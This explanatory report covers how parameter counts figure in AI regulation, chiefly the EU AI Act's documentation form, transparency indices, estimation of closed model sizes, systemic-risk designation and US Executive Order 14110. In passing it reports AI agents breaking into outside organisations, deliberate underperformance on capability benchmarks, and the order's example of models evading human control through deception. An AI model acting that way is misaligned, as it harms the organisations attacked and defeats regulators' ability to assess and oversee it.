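Companies that modify someone else's model get narrower relief. If the change is large enough to make the company the provider of the modified model, its commitments under the Code cover only the modification. The company names the original model in a separate field. This matters when the original is closed, because the company may not know that model's exact parameter count.

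### Confidentiality

Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act to everything obtained under Article 53. Authorities that receive the form must respect trade secrets and protect the information against cyberattack. The AI Office can therefore know a closed model's size to two significant figures without being free to publish it.

It's less clear whether a downstream provider may reveal the band. In the March 2025 draft, a note on the form applied Article 78 to information shared with the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. The note on the final form no longer mentions downstream providers. But the introduction to the final chapter still puts all recipients under a duty of confidentiality, and the Code's main text still applies Article 78 to what downstream providers receive, so a cautious downstream provider would keep the band confidential.

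The public has no right to either document. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information, so the size of a closed model becomes public only if its developer chooses to disclose it or someone leaks it.

### Signatories and enforcement

Most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, according to a European Commission page on the start of enforcement. Signatories in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither company committed to the form. A provider outside the Code must show the Commission that it complies with Article 53 in some other adequate way. It can't rely on the form's bands as an agreed practice, and the annex it must satisfy requires the number of parameters.

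Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines and, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes, request documents and information, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. The European Commission's *Article 91* contains the power to request documents, and the Code names that article as a basis for requesting entries from the form. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

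Downstream providers can't use these powers themselves, but they can report alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A company could do this if its supplier refused to give it even a range for the parameter count.

The AI Office's first formal requests dealt mainly with matters other than parameter count. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had questioned some developers of the most advanced models about protecting their models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv mentions no request for a parameter count or for the Model Documentation Form, but such a request could easily go unreported. Mätzler, whose firm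 represents providers, writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have drafted the necessary documentation.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests about security after AI agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. The AI Office had first looked at documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily, but considered them insufficient.

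## Parameter counts in voluntary model documentation, and how to check them

Only the provider of a closed model and the AI Office see the exact size reported on the EU's required form, so everyone else depends on what developers choose to publish. The usual format is the model card, a short document released with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that developers, users and regulators could compare models on ethical grounds, such as how well a model works for different groups of people, as well as on standard performance measures.

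The proposal included little about model size. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the card's section on basic details covers the release date, version, type of model, licence, and who is responsible for the model and how to contact them. The proposal's two sample cards described detectors for smiles and toxic text. Anyone deciding whether to use either detector would want to know its error rates and would have little use for its parameter count.

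Size matters more for large language models, because it largely determines what hardware a user needs to run one. Open-weight developers often put the parameter count in the model's name, as in Mistral 7B. They also have some commercial reason to write model cards, since *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that cards have a moderate effect on downloads.

### Size in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

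Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), has a separate indicator for model size: "For all components of the model, is the associated model size disclosed?" A developer had to give the parameter count of each component to one significant figure, for example 500 billion for a text encoder and 20 billion for an image encoder. Under this lenient standard, OpenAI could have reported GPT-3's 175 billion parameters as 200 billion. Rounding to one figure can change a count by up to a third, compared with 5% for rounding to two figures, as on the EU's form.

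The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), merged size into a broader indicator, "Are all basic model properties disclosed?" The properties are input types, output types, size, components and architecture. A company must disclose all five to earn the point, so it would get no credit for publishing only a model's parameter count.

This indicator is one of four on model information. The others cover the detailed architecture, the models that the model derives from, and the time and compute it needs for a sample task. The company totals show who earned the point for basic properties:

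- Seven companies disclosed what their model derives from, and only seven scored anything at all, so each of the seven has that point. It is Anthropic's only one.
- Only IBM and Writer disclosed time and compute. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta have three points each, which must include basic properties and detailed architecture.
- IBM has all four points, which brings the number of companies with the architecture point to five. Wan and colleagues report exactly five, so Writer's third point must be for basic properties.

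| Company | Model scored | Weights | Model information (out of 4) | Basic properties, including size | Overall score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 4 | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 3 | Yes | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 3 | Yes | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 1 | No | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 0 | No | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 0 | No | 39 |
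| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 0 | No | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 3 | Yes | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 3 | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 3 | Yes | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | 0 | No | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 0 | No | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 0 | No | 14 |

All five open-weight developers earned the point, but they could hardly have hidden the size, since anyone can count the parameters in a weight file. Of the eight closed developers, only Writer earned it. Five companies that didn't earn it (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) had signed the EU's full Code of Practice, which commits them to recording their exact parameter count for the AI Office. The Code seems to have had little effect on what they tell the public, though it was only a few months old at the time.

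EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, objected that much of the Index measures whether a project happened to document very specific things in a particular format. The original size indicator is among the least vulnerable to this criticism, because a developer either gives a number or doesn't. The merged indicator is more vulnerable, because a company could score zero either for withholding its parameter count or for giving the count but leaving out something else.

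### How closed developers stopped publishing counts

OpenAI published GPT-3's size in 2020, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld that model's size, citing competition and safety. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* used GPT-4 as an example of declining openness, because OpenAI had said it would not be transparent about most aspects of the model.

It's hard to measure the decline across the industry. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the average score for "model basics" was 89%, but size was only one of six indicators in that group. The 14 developers earned about 75 of the 84 available points. Anywhere from none to all nine of the missing points could have been for size, so between five and 14 developers disclosed it. In the 2025 edition, six of 13 developers passed a stricter test for disclosing size. These results are consistent with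 either a steep fall in disclosure or no fall.

Mistral's entry was the open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed model Medium 3 in 2025. The company earned no points on model information for Medium 3.

Closed frontier labs still did not disclose parameter counts in mid-2026, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a study that includes models released up to June. This implies that the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the long safety reports that accompany their new models, gave no count either. Li had known counts for 93 open-weight models from 19 companies. The largest were DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with a trillion.

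### Reasons for and against disclosure

In 2025, Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary and that keeping it secret protected its competitive advantage. Google gave a more specific reason. Wan and colleagues quote its argument that compute and parameter figures, combined with information on architecture and training data, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer its models.

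The first half of Google's argument is partly right. A competitor who knows a dense model's parameter count and training compute can use the 6 · P · D formula to calculate how many tokens its developer used. But this justifies withholding only one of the two numbers, and Google withholds both. The security argument is weaker, because Google doesn't describe any attack that a parameter count would make possible, and open-weight developers publish the count together with the weights, which are far more useful to an attacker.

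Another objection is that the public can learn little about risk from the number. Li cites the "Densing Law", a finding that language models' capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li says a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard benchmarks. At the stated rate, a tenfold gain would take about a year, so the example suggests slower progress than the law does. Even at the slower pace, a parameter count without a release date is a poor guide to what a model can do.

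The case for disclosing parameter counts is stronger for estimating energy use and for research. Someone who knows a model's active parameter count can estimate the compute behind each answer, which gives a rough idea of how much energy the model uses compared with others. Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their models, so outsiders have few other figures to start from. Researchers who study how knowledge or reasoning changes with size also need the counts. Without the counts, they have to work with open-weight models and hope that their results carry over to the closed models most people use.

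Confidential disclosure to a regulator, as in the EU, answers the trade-secret objection but does nothing for researchers or customers.

### Counting from the weights

Anyone with the weight files can verify a parameter count just by adding up the array sizes listed in the file headers. The main risk is counting the wrong things, such as the fixed grids in GPT-2's file. Compressed models can also be miscounted. Developers often shrink a model by storing each parameter in four bits, and the software may then pack two parameters into each byte. A program that counts each stored byte as one parameter would report half the true number.

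An inspector could check a closed model in the same way without taking a copy, because the list of array shapes is enough. The inspector would then have to establish that the files belong to the model customers use. This is a problem even for open-weight models, which many companies host for others. Li cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues, who compared the outputs of 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with those of the original weights and found that 11 differed. An inspector could use the same kind of comparison to check whether the files match the service.

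### Estimating from price and speed

Outsiders without the weights have to infer a model's size from how it behaves. One method uses the speed and price of its answers. To generate a token, the hardware must read all the active parameters from memory. Suppose a chip can read 2 trillion bytes per second and each parameter takes up one byte. A dense model with 70 billion parameters can then generate at most about 29 tokens per second for one user. An outsider who measured 29 tokens per second could work backwards to about 70 billion parameters.

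But the provider may have split the model across eight chips that read in parallel, which raises the limit to about 230 tokens per second. It may also have stored each parameter in half a byte, which doubles that limit. The provider's price helps narrow the possibilities, because eight chips cost more than one, but each chip serves many users at once and the price includes an unknown profit margin.

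*Inference economics of language models* (2025) sets out the full trade-off between speed and cost per token. It accounts for arithmetic, memory, network speed and delays, and finds the arrangement of chips and users that gives the highest speed at each cost. The calculation starts from a known model, whereas anyone estimating a closed model's size has to guess the arrangement, which Li says makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two or more. For a sparse model, reading speed depends mainly on the active parameters, so a size estimate based on speed can miss most of the total.

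### Estimating from factual recall

Li's own method measures how many obscure facts a model has stored. Earlier experiments found that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a museum's founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any of 500 years. Better training can't reduce that by much, because the year can't be inferred from other facts the model has stored. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such years, so a model that stored more would have to be larger.

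Asking a model hundreds of millions of questions is impractical, so Li wrote 1,400, divided into seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution or landmark. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of supporting evidence, such as a paper or a co-author, and the hardest of these concern researchers with 10 to 50 citations. After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li compared the scores of the 93 open-weight models with their known sizes. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. To estimate a closed model's size, Li finds the parameter count at which an open-weight model would typically get the same score.

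To test the method, Li left out each open-weight model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, which Li acknowledges is wider than the uncertainty from price and speed. The next table compares some of the results with the eight size bands on the EU's form.

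| Closed model | Li's estimate (parameters) | 90% interval | EU size bands that the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | Over a trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | Over a trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 943 billion to 9.6 trillion | Top two |
| Grok-4 | 2.0 trillion | 619 billion to 6.3 trillion | Top two |
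| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion | Three, from 50 billion to a trillion |

For the first two models, a downstream provider would learn about as much from the estimate as from the official band. Li excludes the Gemini 3 models because one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was used to sort the hardest questions into tiers, which inflates the family's scores.

The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably much too low. Li's estimates for the Opus models without extended reasoning fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals, which score zero. The score rises by 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so a model that loses five points to refusals appears to be half its real size. Extended reasoning can have a larger effect. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points,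 which corresponds to a twelvefold difference in estimated size for the same weights.

Li describes the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds, but the method can also overestimate a model's size. It overestimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and underestimated Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. Li also excluded some models from the calibration because they refused excessively or because later training had damaged their recall, so the reported error may be too small for closed models with strict refusal training. Only two of the calibration models have a trillion parameters or more, while most of the closed models in the table seem to be in that range.

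Newer models might store facts more efficiently, which would cause the method to overestimate their size. Li found no statistically significant improvement over time at a given size across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, but the data don't exclude a modest one. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, estimated sizes would inflate by a factor of about 1.8 per year.

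Two other studies from 2026 support the link between memory and size. *Predictable Confabulations* tests recall of scholarly references and finds that it depends on both the parameter count and how often a topic appears in the training data. Together these explain about 60% of the variation in recall among 16 dense models from four families. Recall is near zero for small models on rare topics, rises steadily with model size and topic frequency, then levels off. A test therefore needs questions that range widely in difficulty, because large models all do well on the easy ones.

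In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) measures how accurately models have memorised well-known texts, instead of obscure facts. He tests each model on fragments of different lengths from many texts, combines the results into a single score, and converts that score into a parameter count, which he presents as a lower bound. A separate statistical test determines which of two models is larger. For closed models, the method recovers the order of model sizes within each developer's product range. It also suggests that some developers have made their models much larger with each generation, while others have kept theirs within a strict size limit.

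Li found that recall in sparse models follows the total parameter count more closely than the active count, whereas speed would be expected to follow the active count more closely. A large gap between estimates based on recall and on speed could therefore indicate a sparse design, but both estimates are so uncertain that only a very large gap would be useful evidence.

A regulator could use these methods to question a declared count only if the discrepancy were large. If a provider declared 100 billion parameters and the recall test gave an estimate of a trillion, the declared figure would be well below the 90% interval, which starts at about 310 billion. Given errors like the one for Nemotron-70B, the regulator would still need to see the array shapes before accusing the provider of a false declaration.

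## Parameter count among the criteria for designating systemic-risk models

The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider a model's parameter count when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic-risk model. Article 51(1) provides two routes to systemic-risk status. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, "having regard to the criteria set out in Annex XIII". For example, the Commission could designate a chatbot model trained with 8·10^24 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, if tens of thousands of European companies relied on it.

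### From alert to reassessment

The European Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires an alert to have the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 members if all seats are filled.

The experts may first want figures that a closed developer hasn't published, such as the parameter count, but they can't demand these themselves. The member in charge of the task needs the backing of a third of the panel to approach the AI Office, which can refuse a request it finds unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Office agrees, the Commission asks the provider, and only the member in charge and the contributors (normally two) see the answer. Most of the panel could therefore vote on an alert without knowing how many parameters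 the model has.

The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks, according to Springlex's copy of the provision, *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It then either closes the alert or uses its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which include requesting documents and evaluating the model. Designation isn't listed as an option, so an alert presumably leads to an investigation before any designation. The parameter count should be easy to get at that stage, because the AI Office can request the exact figure.

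The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure for designation. A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above the compute threshold can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk. The article doesn't give this option to a provider facing designation under Annex XIII, but that provider can probably argue its case anyway. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission promises to send a notifying provider a draft decision, hear its views and give it access to the file before rejecting its arguments. It bases this promise on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The right to be heard under that article applies to any individual decision that would harm the person concerned, so it should cover designations too.

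The stricter duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months. (It can also ask the EU courts to annul the decision.)

A parameter count will seldom be a new reason to reconsider a designation, because it usually stays the same after release. Its significance can change, however, because the most advanced models keep improving and the Commission therefore doesn't treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. A provider could argue that a count that was exceptional at designation has since become ordinary.

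The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it under the first route but didn't. It doesn't need Annex XIII for this, so the parameter count is irrelevant. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify it.

### The seven criteria

Annex XIII, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, lists seven criteria. The table compares them with those in an earlier draft of the annex from the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), and with the examples in the European Commission's *Recital 111*.

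| Criterion in Annex XIII | In the draft of November 2023? | Among recital 111's examples? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Yes, as an alternative to (b) | No |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Yes, as an alternative to (a) | Yes |
| (c) Training compute in FLOP, or a combination of other variables such as estimated cost, time or energy | Cost only | No |
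| (d) Types of input and output, such as text to image or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | No | Types of input and output only |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Benchmarks only | Autonomy, scalability and tools only |
| (f) High impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No, but a separate trigger | Business users |
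| (g) Number of registered end-users | No | Yes |

The recital introduces its examples with "such as", so leaving out the parameter count doesn't weaken the criterion legally. The parameter count is nevertheless the only one of the seven criteria that the recital never mentions. The examples also omit compute and benchmarks, but both appear earlier in the recital, in connection with the first route.

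The European Commission has also drawn attention to other criteria. Its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples. In a later answer about AI agents, the Commission wrote that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation.

### How the parameter count became a separate criterion

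In November 2023, the Act's negotiators disagreed about how to identify the most powerful models (law firm Taylor Wessing, 2023). Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four preliminary criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, a summary of a Euractiv story.

The Spanish presidency of the Council combined thresholds with discretion in its compromise text of 28 November. A model that had used more than 10^26 FLOP or had at least 10,000 registered business users would have entered the upper tier unless its provider could show that it posed no systemic risk. For other models, a short annex listed three criteria: the number of parameters "or" the quality or size of the data set, the cost of training, and performance benchmarks. Because of the "or", the Commission could have satisfied the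 first criterion by looking only at the data.

By 7 December, just before the political agreement, the negotiators had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which also relays Euractiv's reporting, mentions a new annex whose criteria included business users and the model's parameters. EU ambassadors endorsed a full text on 2 February 2024. Its annex, reproduced as *Annex IXc*, already listed the seven criteria in almost their final wording, with the number of parameters as a separate point.

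So during those two months, the drafters turned an optional measure of scale into one the Commission must always consider. None of these texts explains why. Perhaps the drafters thought the number deserved separate attention, or perhaps they were just tidying clumsy wording.

In the November text, a model could qualify for designation if its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those in two other conditions, one about capabilities and one about reach. The negotiators later dropped reach as a separate condition, but the final Act still refers to an "impact" equivalent to that in point (a), which now concerns only capabilities. The Commission may therefore have to decide for itself what counts as an equivalent impact. A parameter count won't help much with that, because it is at best evidence of what a model can do and doesn't show how many people use it.

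### A duty to consider the count, with no threshold

Annex XIII states that the Commission "shall take into account" the criteria. This is stricter than the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December agreement, identifies that act as one of the sources for the rules on general-purpose AI. When the Commission designates a platform that falls short of the Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds, it need consider only some of the listed factors, as far as they are relevant. Annex XIII has no such qualification, so the Commission seems obliged to consider the parameter count every time, and a provider could challenge a decision that ignored it.

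The Commission doesn't have to give parameter count much weight. The annex sets no parameter threshold and doesn't rank the criteria, so being first on the list has no legal effect. Only the criterion on market impact comes with a figure, 10,000 registered business users. Even a model that reaches this figure isn't automatically a systemic-risk model, because recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. *GPAI Consultation*, the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe's reply to the Commission's 2025 consultation, also treats the annex as a balancing exercise, and recommends the same approach for deciding which models are general-purpose. The Commission could designate a popular model with 7 billion parameters and not an obscure one with 2 trillion, provided it explained why.

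This flexibility leaves providers uncertain. A company can calculate before training whether a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but it can't predict whether the Commission will find 300 billion parameters significant. A fixed threshold of 300 billion parameters would remove that uncertainty, but a company could stay below it by building a model with 299 billion parameters and training it for longer.

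Like the Act's documentation annexes, Annex XIII doesn't define the number of parameters, so it leaves open whether to count total or active parameters. The Commission's guidelines complicate the count further by treating everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model. Providers often make a smaller version of a model by distillation, which means training it to imitate the larger one. If a company distils a 500-billion-parameter model into one with 50 billion, the Commission may regard the two as a single model with two parameter counts.

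### What the count adds to data size and compute

The 6 · P · D formula can be used to calculate any one of a dense model's parameter count, training tokens and training compute from the other two. A dense model trained with 9·10^24 FLOP on 3 trillion tokens must have about 500 billion parameters, so an official who already knows the compute and the number of tokens learns little from the parameter count. Treating parameter count and compute as separate evidence that a model is powerful also risks double counting, because a large parameter count is one reason a model needs a lot of compute.

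The parameter count is more useful when another figure, such as training compute, is missing. The developer of an open-weight model may disclose how many tokens it trained the model on but not how much compute it used. An official can then count the parameters in the weight files and estimate the compute from the two numbers, without the developer's cooperation. The annex would also allow an estimate based on training cost, but that depends on chip prices and discounts that outsiders rarely know.

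Officials can also use the parameter count to detect repeated training data. For Model G, from the Commission's list of small reference models, 2.6 billion parameters and 1.5·10^23 FLOP imply about 9.6 trillion training tokens. That is about 158 passes over its 61-billion-token data set, close to the true figure of 164. Without the parameter count, an official who knew the compute and the size of the data set could not tell a small model trained many times on the same text from a much larger one trained once.

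Parameter count also affects how much compute and memory a model needs to run. Suppose that one dense model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, and another has 50 billion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Both took 9·10^24 FLOP to train. The smaller one needs about a tenth of the compute for each token it generates, and at one byte per parameter it fits into 50 gigabytes of memory instead of 500. A company could offer it to far more people on the same hardware, and if someone stole the weights, many more people could run them. For risks that depend on scale of use, the smaller model is therefore more worrying. The annex doesn't specify whether a higher or a lower parameter count should favour designation.

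The parameter count also has a small role in the first route. A provider that contests the presumption at 10^25 FLOP should present actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information that bears on capabilities, including the number of parameters, the architecture and the number of training examples. A provider might cite a low parameter count to explain why a long training run produced a model with modest capabilities, but it would need the benchmark results to show that they were modest.

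### Research on applying the criteria

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, recruited 15 outside experts in 2024 to work out how to classify models. They produced six studies, on compute thresholds, the definition of general-purpose models, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach, but none on parameter count.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose measuring capabilities with a set of benchmarks. Their worked example uses more than 30 models and four tests, which cover broad knowledge, graduate-level science, difficult mathematics and programming. They use principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. In earlier research they cite, three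 such combinations accounted for 97% of the variation. Under the proposal, a model has high-impact capabilities if its weighted result reaches that of a reference model. They use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference.

Hobbhahn and colleagues call designating models by their benchmark performance "potentially a more robust approach than using FLOP or model size". One reason is that capabilities depend on the quality of the training data, which the amount of compute doesn't reflect. Parameter count doesn't reflect it either. But a company could make its model underperform on purpose, and benchmarks quickly become outdated. They recommend safeguards against deliberate underperformance and updating the benchmarks every six months. The performance of GPT-4o, released in 2024, would already be far too low a threshold for the most advanced models.

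*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which benchmarks can't measure. It proposes that larger providers report each month how many users sent more than a set number of requests. This is a better measure than the annex's "registered" users, which could include people who signed up once and never came back. The paper rejects surveys because most people don't know which model is behind the service they use, and download counts because a download isn't evidence of use.

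Röttger and colleagues worry about political, social and cultural biases that do little harm in a single conversation but could shift public opinion across millions of them. A model doesn't have to be especially capable to have this effect. They concede that such risks are probably less severe than those from the most capable models, but think they are almost certainly occurring already. If the Commission accepted this argument, it could designate quite a small model, and the model's low parameter count would be a weak argument against designation.

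Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* that compute indicates a model's capabilities before release better than any other available metric, which bears indirectly on how much weight parameter count deserves. But the Commission can also designate a model after release, when it can test the model and count its users and so has less need for any indicator based on size.

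### Amending the annex

The Commission can itself fill many of the gaps in Annex XIII, because Article 52(4) empowers it to amend the annex by delegated act, "specifying and updating the criteria". It could define the parameter count as the total, set a threshold or explain how the criteria relate to one another. It's less clear whether the Commission could delete the parameter criterion. Removing an obsolete measure might count as updating, but opponents could argue that the legislators wanted the Commission to refine their list, not shorten it.

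The Council's text of November 2023 would have used implementing acts, which give member states more influence. Algolia's *Article 52b*, an undated later draft, uses delegated acts instead, as Parliament preferred, and adds the right to a reassessment after six months. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 changed neither Article 52 nor Annex XIII.

New criteria don't seem imminent. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal Commission document had "de-prioritized" the rules on criteria for designating systemic-risk models. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which summarizes the same document, it was unclear whether this ruled out adoption in 2026. The priorities included a review of the compute threshold.

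The first item on the Commission's list was an act on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. This was probably the act described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. That act entered into force on 10 August 2026 and covers model evaluations and proceedings that can end in a fine. This order is understandable, because the Commission can already designate models under the existing annex, even though the annex is vague.

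As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII. It may have had little need to, since frontier models are likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and their providers must then notify the Commission. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, but not its reasons for including each one. If it designates a model, the public may not learn how the parameter count affected the decision.

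## Parameter thresholds in United States orders and bills

In the United States, the best-known parameter threshold was at least ten times the EU's mark of one billion. It appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the government published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order uses parameter count as one of the conditions for a "dual-use foundation model", its category for powerful and potentially dangerous models. Several bills have since copied parts of this definition, usually with a lower count.

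### Five conditions, all required

Under section 3(k) of the order, a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that:

1. is trained on broad data;
2. generally uses self-supervision;
3. "contains at least tens of billions of parameters";
4. is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
5. performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

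The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards don't take a model out of the category. If a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses because of its safety training, it still meets the fifth condition.

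Because a model must meet all five conditions, the parameter clause can only narrow the category. Suppose a company trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on text from across the web, and customers use it for tasks as varied as legal drafting and programming. A tester finds that it can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The model meets the other four conditions, including the one about danger, but it is not a dual-use foundation model because 8 billion parameters is fewer than "tens of billions", whereas a 70-billion-parameter model that gave the same help would qualify.

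A model can also drop out of the category after its release. Pruning, a common way to make models cheaper to run, removes the parameters that matter least. If someone prunes a fifth of a 12-billion-parameter open-weight model, it has 9.6 billion parameters left and perhaps most of its original abilities.

The order doesn't explain the figure, but it was probably meant to spare small companies and universities from testing whether their models were dangerous. Testing for weapons knowledge takes specialists and time, while developers already know how many parameters their models have. If only very large models had dangerous abilities, the clause would have avoided a lot of testing without exempting any dangerous models.

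The threshold is loosely worded. "Tens of billions" could mean 10 billion or, since "tens" is plural, 20 billion, so a company with a 12-billion-parameter model would have had to guess whether it met the threshold. The order qualifies the second condition with "generally" but not the third, the parameter count, so a regulator has no flexibility to include a slightly smaller model.

### The reporting duty used compute

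Under Section 4.2(a), the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

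Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds for AI models without reference to parameter count. Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would make a model reportable. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The order also used the 10^26 figure, together with a condition on the computing cluster, in its provision for reports from cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models.

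The 6 · P · D formula shows how little the parameter clause could add. A dense model with 10 billion parameters would reach the general threshold after

10^26 / (6 · 10^10) ≈ 1.7·10^15 training tokens

That is about 46 times the 36 trillion tokens behind the European Commission's Models C and E. A developer with enough chips for such a run would almost certainly train a larger model instead, so nearly every model above 10^26 operations would have had tens of billions of parameters anyway. A high parameter count alone could not make a model reportable either. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI trained it with less than 1/300 of the threshold compute.

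The clause could matter for biological models, because their compute threshold is a thousand times lower. A dense model with 5 billion parameters would pass 10^23 operations after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens, which is feasible. Its developer could argue that section 4.2(a) requires reports only on dual-use foundation models, and that a model with 5 billion parameters can't be one. The government could reply that section 4.2(b) applies the reporting duty to "any model" above the threshold. The government's reading seems stronger, since the lower threshold would otherwise miss many of the biological models it was presumably meant to cover.

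### The definition in the report on open weights

The parameter clause had more influence on a separate task in the order, a report on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. Section 4.6, which required the report, gave no compute figure to replace the definition. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency.

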